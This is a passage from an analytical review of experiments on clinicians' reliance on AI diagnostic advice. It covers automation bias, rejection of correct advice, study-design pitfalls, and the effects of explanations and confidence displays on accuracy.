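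It also matters which cases get wrong advice, because the effect of the advice can be confused with that of difficulty. In the ear study, the wrong advice came with harder photographs. Giving some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same photograph would have separated the two effects. The FDA recommends against adding cases to a study because of how the software performed on them. That makes sense for estimating a product's benefit, but an experiment on human oversight may have to add such cases to get enough errors.

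Practice cases can shape trust before the experiment begins. Dratsch and colleagues started with 10 mammograms on which the supposed AI was always right, then made it wrong on 12 of the next 40. A tool that errs 30% of the time would get 10 in a row right only about 3% of the time, so participants had good reason to overestimate it. The knee researchers instead showed clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to depend on it completely. The mammogram study resembles a good tool suddenly getting worse, while the knee study resembles a careful introduction to a new tool. I would not expect the same amount of over-reliance in both, even with identical cases.

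### Deciding what counts as right

Every measure of reliance depends on a reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct. For the knee scans, the reference standard was the finding at surgery or, for patients who had no operation, the judgment of two surgeons and a radiologist. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found twelve studies that used group consensus, one that relied on a single senior reader, and others that used tissue samples.

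Mistakes in the reference standard matter most when the AI is accurate. Suppose an AI gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on 5 cases in 100, and the reference standard is wrong on 5 others. The researchers will count 10 AI errors, but the AI was right in 5 of them. A clinician who accepted the AI's correct advice in those 5 cases will appear to have over-relied on it.

Written cases often have no single right answer. In the GPT-4 trial, experts scored physicians' reasoning against a rubric without knowing who had used the model. Blinding stops scorers from favouring the group they expect to do better, but it may fail if AI-assisted answers have a recognizable style.

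Preregistration means publicly recording the main outcome and planned analysis before collecting data. The pneumothorax study by Cırıl and colleagues shows how much choosing the analysis later could change the result. Before the AI's mark appeared, the team asked physicians whether they saw a pneumothorax, and afterwards it asked whether they would order a CT scan. Because these are different questions, 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. The intention to order CT scans rose by 18.6 points with those pairs included and by 5.1 points without them. The team had planned both analyses and reported both, but a team with no plan could have reported only the result it preferred.

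### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 observations

If 50 clinicians each judge 20 cases, the researchers have 1,000 answers. But a skilled clinician tends to be right repeatedly, so one person's answers partly repeat the same information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per clinician, and *ρ* is how strongly answers from the same clinician resemble each other, from 0 (no more than answers from different clinicians) to 1 (identical). With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 2.9, or 345, independent ones.

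Answers also cluster by case, since some cases are hard for everyone. Each case has 50 answers, and if their *ρ* is 0.2, this adds 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 to the design effect, bringing it to 12.7. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information as 79 independent ones. If average accuracy is 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 80%, compared with about 67% to 73% when clustering is ignored.

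Recruiting 50 more clinicians would raise the number of effective observations from 79 to only 88, while adding 20 more cases would raise it to 136. Researchers often add clinicians instead, because sending a short online survey to more people is easier than lengthening it. Fewer effective observations are usually lost when the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI, because much of the variation in clinicians' skill and case difficulty cancels out. The remaining loss depends on how much the effect of AI varies between clinicians and between cases.

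Some published studies still overlook the fact that answers from the same reader or about the same case are not independent. Cırıl and colleagues analysed 4,620 pairs of answers, from 231 physicians and 20 X-rays, as if they were independent. Their main result is probably large enough to hold up after correcting for this, but a subgroup result from 53 specialists and 10 X-rays (*p* = 0.022) might no longer be statistically significant. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sample size of 360 readings, which came from nine readers and 20 cases.

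### When the AI is wrong too often

AI errors are hard to study at their natural rate, so researchers add more. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI wrong in 30% of test cases, which Sánchez points out is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians in one group received LLM advice with serious errors in three of six written cases.

The effect on net benefit is easy to calculate. Take clinicians much like the dermatology physicians who used CORA. They are right 70% of the time alone, switch to the AI's answer in 65% of cases where only the AI is right, and switch in 35% of cases where only they are right. If their behaviour stays the same at every error rate, the results for 100 cases are:

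| AI error rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9.8 | 12.3 | −2.5 |
| 30% | 13.7 | 7.4 | +6.3 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 1.2 | +17.3 |

Researchers can correct for an inflated AI error rate by reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately, then recalculating the overall result for a realistic error rate. But this assumes people check an AI that is wrong one time in 20 as carefully as one that is wrong half the time.

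Studies that use a high proportion of positive cases may underestimate how many clinicians miss in practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of all cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

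The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that when disease is rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report it. They also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the AUC. Readers may therefore distinguish cancer from normal tissue just as well when cancer is rare, but require stronger evidence before reporting it.

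Adding more checkers may not reduce the number of rare targets missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed over half of the targets when 10% of cases contained one, and pooling more people's judgements did not reduce the misses.

An AI error is a different kind of target from a tumour, but research on automation has found a similar pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Vigilance may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents on non-medical tasks, some of which contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a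 visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, but an experiment with errors in half its cases could keep participants alert throughout.

In the table's example, suppose clinicians become so much less vigilant at a 5% error rate that they give up their right answer every time the AI is wrong. They would lose 3.5 right answers per 100 cases instead of 1.2, and the net gain would still be about 15. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool could accept that uncertainty, but a hospital relying on clinicians to stop the AI's errors could not, because nearly three times as many errors would get past them.

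*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reweights its accuracy figures to the real frequency of cancer. Because the extra cancers may have made readers more vigilant, it treats its findings on behaviour as comparisons between conditions. Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases but cannot show how readers would behave if cancers or AI errors were rare.

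Testing that directly takes many more cases. To see one clinician respond to 20 errors at a 5% error rate, researchers need 400 cases. The knee clinicians took about 9 seconds per scan with AI, so 400 scans would take roughly an hour, but 400 written cases at 10 minutes each would take 67 hours. To reduce the time each clinician spends, researchers could give each one 20 cases, with wrong AI advice on one, and vary which case that is between clinicians. With 200 clinicians, they would get 200 responses to wrong advice, 10 for each case, and each clinician would still use an AI that was right 95% of the time.

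## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

The best-known figures on over-reliance come from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The least experienced of the 27 radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the supposed AI was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

When the advice was right, experienced radiologists and beginners both still gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. When the advice was wrong, the experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to be right. Experience seems to have helped these radiologists spot bad advice without making them less willing to take good advice, although 27 people split by experience is a small sample. Without unaided readings for comparison, these figures cannot show how much harm the wrong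 advice did.

A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on a radiology news site, the team gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with a standard model's predictions, and 61.7% with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI system could be biased against particular groups of patients.

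The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the standard ones raised it by 2.9. If clinicians reacted the same way in a hospital, it would take about four standard predictions to offset each biased one.

### Physicians trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which should have made them harder to mislead. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive unmodified recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate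 errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

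Those averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the flawed set had no seeded errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, physicians given the flawed set put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with seeded errors. So they usually reached the right diagnosis even when the advice was wrong, but far less often than physicians with good advice. Everyone in the trial had the training, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped. Qazi's group has since run another trial on warning signals.

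The trial also had no group working without AI, so although it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Advice with errors in half the cases helped these physicians if they would have scored 65% alone, but hurt them if they would have scored 80%. Sánchez calls this type of evidence a "signal", a label for findings that rest on a single study or lack the comparison needed to support them.

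Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's wrong opinion will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

A control group that received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name would show whether the source matters. If physicians did equally badly in both groups, the computer's advice would have no special influence. A third group with no recommendations would show whether the wrong advice did any harm. The trial would also need to give correct advice under both labels, since physicians might trust a colleague more or less than a computer regardless of the advice.

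A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the clinician would have believed the same error from a colleague, but the remedy depends on why clinicians follow wrong advice. If they trust AI too much, it makes sense to teach them about its weaknesses. If they accept any confident recommendation, they need time and information to check it.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in most of these experiments never found out during the task whether the advice was right. Clinicians in practice sometimes find out, because they see whether patients get better. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether such feedback would correct a false AI classification.

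Physicians in the study imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious, unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was false in both experiments. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

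| | Patients labelled high sensitivity | Patients labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for low-sensitivity patients but too high for high-sensitivity patients. They left only about 3 of 30 high-sensitivity patients untreated, so they saw little of what happened without the drug. Treating that group more often also produced more recoveries. At these treatment rates and recovery odds, about 19 of 30 high-sensitivity patients would recover, compared with 14 of 30 low-sensitivity patients. A physician who counted recoveries without allowing for the difference in treatment would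 conclude that the AI had been right. The difference in recoveries is also a measure of harm, because about five more low-sensitivity patients would have recovered if physicians had ignored the labels and treated both groups equally often.

The useless drug's lack of effect was easier to detect. The average physician left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway, yet the physicians rated the drug near the middle of the scale. Sixty patients are too few for one physician to rule out a modest difference between the groups. But chance errors would have favoured each label about equally often, and the physicians' errors followed the AI's classification.

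Some deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the physicians' early treatment decisions, but a weaker defence of the effectiveness ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

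No group saw the same labels from a source other than AI, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers without describing the classification as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, their general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was. A false label may therefore be enough to produce the pattern, whether or not it is attributed to AI. The physicians came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They also had only a label and an outcome to consider, far less information than they would have in a real clinic.

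### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Clinicians who do not adopt an AI's number may still move towards it. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images and repeated the task two weeks later with help from a real AI system. The system's predictions were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many others. In each round, the experts had only 10 seconds per image for half of the set.

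With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing, and the cutoff for one such test is 25%. The experts switched to the AI's side of that cutoff 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

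Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates made with AI. They note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. But the 560 include estimates where the expert was wrong to begin with or the AI was right, so the expert could not have given up a right answer for wrong advice. If this error had been possible in 150 of the 560, for example, the experts would have made it in 25% of those. The 7% rate therefore can't be compared with the RSR from other experiments.

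Time pressure did not make these errors more common; there were 19 with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error was larger with the time limit, at 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases and so much variation between them, the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence on anchoring comes from a statistical model that predicts each expert's second estimate from their first estimate, which had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, which had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it, which suggests that experts rely more on the AI under time pressure.

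These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI would still often give a similar estimate, because both estimates are based on the same tissue. Hurried first estimates are also less precise, so they predict the second ones less well, and the statistical model may attribute some of their lost weight to the AI. A control group that estimated every image twice without AI would show how much of the apparent anchoring is real. The effect was smaller but still present in a separate analysis of poor AI predictions, so shared accuracy cannot easily explain all of it.

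### Right advice that clinicians reject

Dermatologists had nearly the opposite problem in an experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw an AI's rating and could then adjust their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five randomly chosen images.

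The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of the 5,352 decisions before the advice and 64.9% after it. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 79%. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (a RAIR of 10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (an RSR of 86%). Dermatologists therefore stayed wrong despite right advice in 1,245 decisions, about 15 times as many as the 82 in which they gave up a right answer after wrong advice.

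These numbers also imply that the dermatologists switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (14%) than when it was right (10%). However, Küper and colleagues found that participants moved the slider further towards right advice than wrong advice, by a small but statistically significant margin, so they may have been better at telling good advice from bad than the switching rates alone suggest.

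The scoring may explain the contradiction. For a malignant lesion, only ratings above 60 counted as right, and for a benign one, only ratings of 40 or below. On average, participants moved about a tenth of the way towards the advice. A dermatologist who rates a melanoma at 62 and moves a tenth of the way towards a wrong AI rating of 20 ends at about 58, which no longer counts as right. One who rates it at 45 and moves a tenth of the way towards a right rating of 80 ends at 48.5, which still doesn't count as right. A small adjustment can lose a right answer more easily than it can correct a wrong one. The RAIR of 10% therefore overstates how much these dermatologists ignored the AI, but a tenth is still a very small average shift towards advice from a tool that was more accurate than they were.

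Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found a similar pattern when they pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. The tasks included knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. Participants always recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and most of the simulated AI systems were right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 28% of cases. Based on the published odds ratios, they gave up roughly a fifth of their right answers when the AI was wrong and kept about two thirds of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

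Radiologists reading knee scans switched in 13% of their disagreements with the AI, while orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44% and corrected most of the errors they could. But the X-ray experiment involved only seven specialists, who saw 12 images. Some pooled figures also differ within the paper, such as the average gain in accuracy, which is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results.

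Cabitza and colleagues report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, which Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe as well below chance. Participants earn credit when they handle a disagreement with the AI well. When they and the AI are both right, they earn credit only if they become more confident, and when both are wrong, only if they become less confident. The AI disagreed with participants in about 27% of cases, so a clinician who resolved every disagreement correctly, but whose confidence never changed when the AI agreed, would score about 27%. The 28% score therefore does not mean that clinicians relied on the AI inappropriately in 72% of cases.

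Evidence for under-reliance comes from more than one type of experiment. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, one without AI. Rejecting right advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice did. Surprisingly, people tended to reject right advice when they were very uncertain, even though uncertainty is a good reason to accept help.

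A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues identifies two errors in how radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes its abstract in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Radiologists give the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they fail to account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. A radiologist can therefore underuse the AI when it disagrees and become too confident when it agrees.

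Under-reliance, or rejecting right advice, is often more common than following wrong advice because a good AI is right far more often than it is wrong. But a clinician who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice usually leaves the patient no worse off than without AI, while one who gives up a right answer to follow wrong advice leaves the patient worse off. A hospital that wants its money's worth from the software will worry most about missed corrections, while a safety regulator may care more about the 82 lost right answers than the 1,245 missed corrections.

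### Why the results conflict

Five sets of results allow a direct comparison because the researchers knew each person's answer with and without the advice:

| Task | Right answers lost when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers kept when the AI was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI, Beijing | 24% | 3% |
| Eardrum photographs, Hedman and colleagues | 54% | 49% |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 35% | 36% |
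| Six diagnostic tasks, Cabitza and colleagues | about 20% | about 65% |
| Skin lesions, Küper and colleagues | 14% | 90% |

Part of the conflict comes from when people saw the advice. In the knee and eardrum experiments, participants diagnosed each case afresh while they could see the AI's answer. In the other three, participants had just committed to an answer, which probably made them more stubborn. The most alarming results on over-reliance, from Dratsch, Jabbour and Qazi, also came from studies that did not make participants commit to an answer first. But timing cannot explain all of the conflict, because Gaube and colleagues found under-reliance without asking for a first answer in the same session.

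The task also matters. Chanda's physicians corrected far more of their errors than Küper's dermatologists did, though both groups worked on dermatology. Chanda's AI cited passages that the physicians could read, while Küper's gave a number on a slider, which didn't show the dermatologists what they had missed. Clinicians can recognize a forgotten fact when they read it in a source, but learning that an AI disagrees gives them little help in reassessing a mole they judged harmless.

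An experiment that scores every error equally may also count some sensible rejections of AI advice as under-reliance. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly benign lesion if AI classified it as malignant. When AI classified a suspicious lesion as benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. This difference makes sense because missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

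Experts have more knowledge to help them recognize wrong advice, but they may also give all advice less weight, and the two effects are hard to separate. Dratsch's results look like better recognition. Two other results look more like experts giving all advice less weight. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four experience groups. Among Küper's dermatologists, greater experience went with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, though the effect was small. Accuracy improved by about one point among Küper's participants whether they had more or less than five years of experience, so the experienced group's greater independence did not make them noticeably better at using the AI.

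Knowledge of the specific problem may matter more than seniority. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners (GPs) judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Right advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of GPs correctly rejected a wrong diagnosis. GPs who knew some dermatology did better. The specialists in Küper's study kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 10%, because a GP who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have been wrong already. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, found that trainees and fully trained clinicians responded differently to right and wrong advice. Overall accuracy was 62.5% when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

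This would also explain why the physicians in Vinas's experiments made the same mistakes as internet volunteers. The disease was fictitious, so their medical training gave them no basis for checking the AI's label. Campagner and colleagues conclude that AI systems should adapt to the user's expertise. This evidence suggests that expertise would have to be measured by the user's knowledge of the case at hand, because years in practice are a poor proxy for it.

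How plausible the AI's errors are may matter as much as any of these factors, but none of these experiments isolated its effect. Küper's team chose the wrong ratings at random, so some probably fell on lesions that any dermatologist could classify. Such errors are easy to reject and may also make people doubt the AI's right answers, which would produce the high RSR and low RAIR that the team found. In the eardrum experiment, the wrong advice fell on harder photographs, and participants gave up more than half of their right answers. Chanda's physicians usually gave up a right answer when they saw support for the AI's wrong one, but nearly always kept it when they saw none.

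Researchers could test the effect of plausibility directly by showing clinicians the same chest X-ray of pneumonia and randomly assigning them to receive one of two wrong AI diagnoses. One would be heart failure, which can look similar, and the other a collapsed lung, which should be easy to rule out on that image. If clinicians rejected the collapsed lung but accepted heart failure, a high average RSR would not be very reassuring, because a good AI's errors are likely to be plausible.

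## Do explanations, confidence scores and warnings help people reject wrong advice?

When an AI system gives only a diagnosis, a clinician has little to check it against except the patient. Designers add explanations, confidence scores or warnings, hoping that people will accept correct advice more readily and notice wrong advice. These aims can conflict, because a feature that makes correct advice more convincing can also make wrong advice more convincing. The review by Jackson and colleagues found mixed results for explanations, and newer experiments suggest some reasons for this.

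### What each display adds

| Display | What the user sees | How it could expose a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most influenced the AI | The colour falls on something irrelevant, such as a hair |
| Similar images | Past cases that the AI treats as close matches | The matches look nothing like this patient |
| Written explanation | Reasons in ordinary language | A reason is false or does not support the diagnosis |
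| Confidence score | The AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right | The score is low |
| Past accuracy | How often the AI has been right, overall or on similar cases | The AI has often failed on cases like this |
| Warning | A signal that this answer needs scrutiny | The signal appears |

People can use heat maps, similar images and written explanations to check an AI's answer, and confidence scores, past accuracy and warnings to judge how carefully to check it.

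A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output, but not why. *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that the clinician still has to work out why a coloured region matters, and that this encourages confirmation bias, or reading evidence as support for what one already believes. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, one common type of heat map often colours a broad area instead of a precise structure, and others change substantially after tiny changes to the image.

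Explanations, confidence scores and warnings can help people tell good advice from bad only if they look different when the advice is wrong. A label reading "92% accurate" is the same on every case, so it gives people no reason to reject one answer and accept another.

### Written explanations for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of showing an AI's skin diagnosis to members of the public and to physicians. The diagnosis came with a confidence score only, a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation. Some participants answered before seeing the diagnosis, and others saw it from the start. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations of display and timing.

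In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's photographs and wrong on two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Nearly all of this gain came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanoma. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could be chance.

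The change in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on the display:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. They seem to have differed in how persuasive they were, and there is no sign that any of them improved people's judgement of the advice. Written explanations had the best average accuracy only because the AI was right five times in six. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, written explanations would still beat the score alone on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that compared displays by average accuracy would therefore usually choose the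 one that did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

Compared with the bare score, the written explanation added 4.8 points of benefit when the advice was right and 6.5 points of harm when it was wrong. Each difference on its own could be due to chance, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.032). The combined result is therefore stronger evidence that written explanations increase deference than either difference alone.

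The way the researchers produced these explanations partly accounts for the result. One AI model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the photograph and that diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and prompted it to explain the diagnosis. When the first model was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer. In one case the first model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person can see such a mismatch but may not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

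Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, a written explanation still raised lay participants' accuracy by about 9 points more than a set of similar images did and 11 points more than a heat map did. These participants seem to have responded to being given reasons, whether or not the reasons were good.

### Physicians on a harder task

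In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no patient history. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The share of cases in which any of their diagnoses was right rose twice as much, from 16.1% to about 60%. Many physicians apparently kept their own first choice and listed the AI's diagnosis below it.

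After adjustment, clinicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the confidence score only and by 17.7 points with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's report for MIT News, says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the difference is not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the score only to 4.4 points in favour of the explanations.

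Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy under any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, which is plausible, but the task left little room for a drop. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points, while lay people started at about 70%. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

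The team also gave the task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison for the physicians than the public, whose task was easier. Participants were labelled "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. However, each person saw wrong advice only two or three times. Someone with the physicians' unaided accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being labelled deferential. The label therefore measures a lack of skill as well as deference. This may also be why deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy than other lay people (65.8% compared with 72.5%), which the team interprets as a sign that people who need the most help are the easiest to mislead.

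Written explanations did have one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or refer the patient. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong.

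### Seeing the AI's answer first

Everyone in these experiments answered each case twice. Those who saw the AI's advice first gave their second answer with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only about half a point among lay people and two points among physicians.

The share of deferential participants averaged 8.4 points higher among lay people who saw the AI first, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this rise a weak point in the physicians' resilience. That article comes from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, and discusses the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

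The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point rise amounts to about four people. Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence is weaker than that, because final accuracy was equal and the shift, on a flawed measure, amounted to only a few people.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

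*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. In the study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Each case had a short history and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

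Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw the single diagnosis scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw the list 2.5 points higher, but either gain could be due to chance. The 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of having AI as well as the benefit of the format. Compared with the single diagnosis, the step-by-step format itself added 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

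Some of that lead came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right (80%) instead of 15 (75%). Radiologists accepted about nine in ten right diagnoses, so one more could raise their average accuracy by up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. If half of them would have solved that case despite wrong advice, the gain would be only 2 points. Better advice could therefore explain between about a quarter and three fifths of the 7.2-point lead.

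When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI was right, the step-by-step group still did better. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases seem to have qualified, and radiologists without AI already got 77.6% of them right, so this analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

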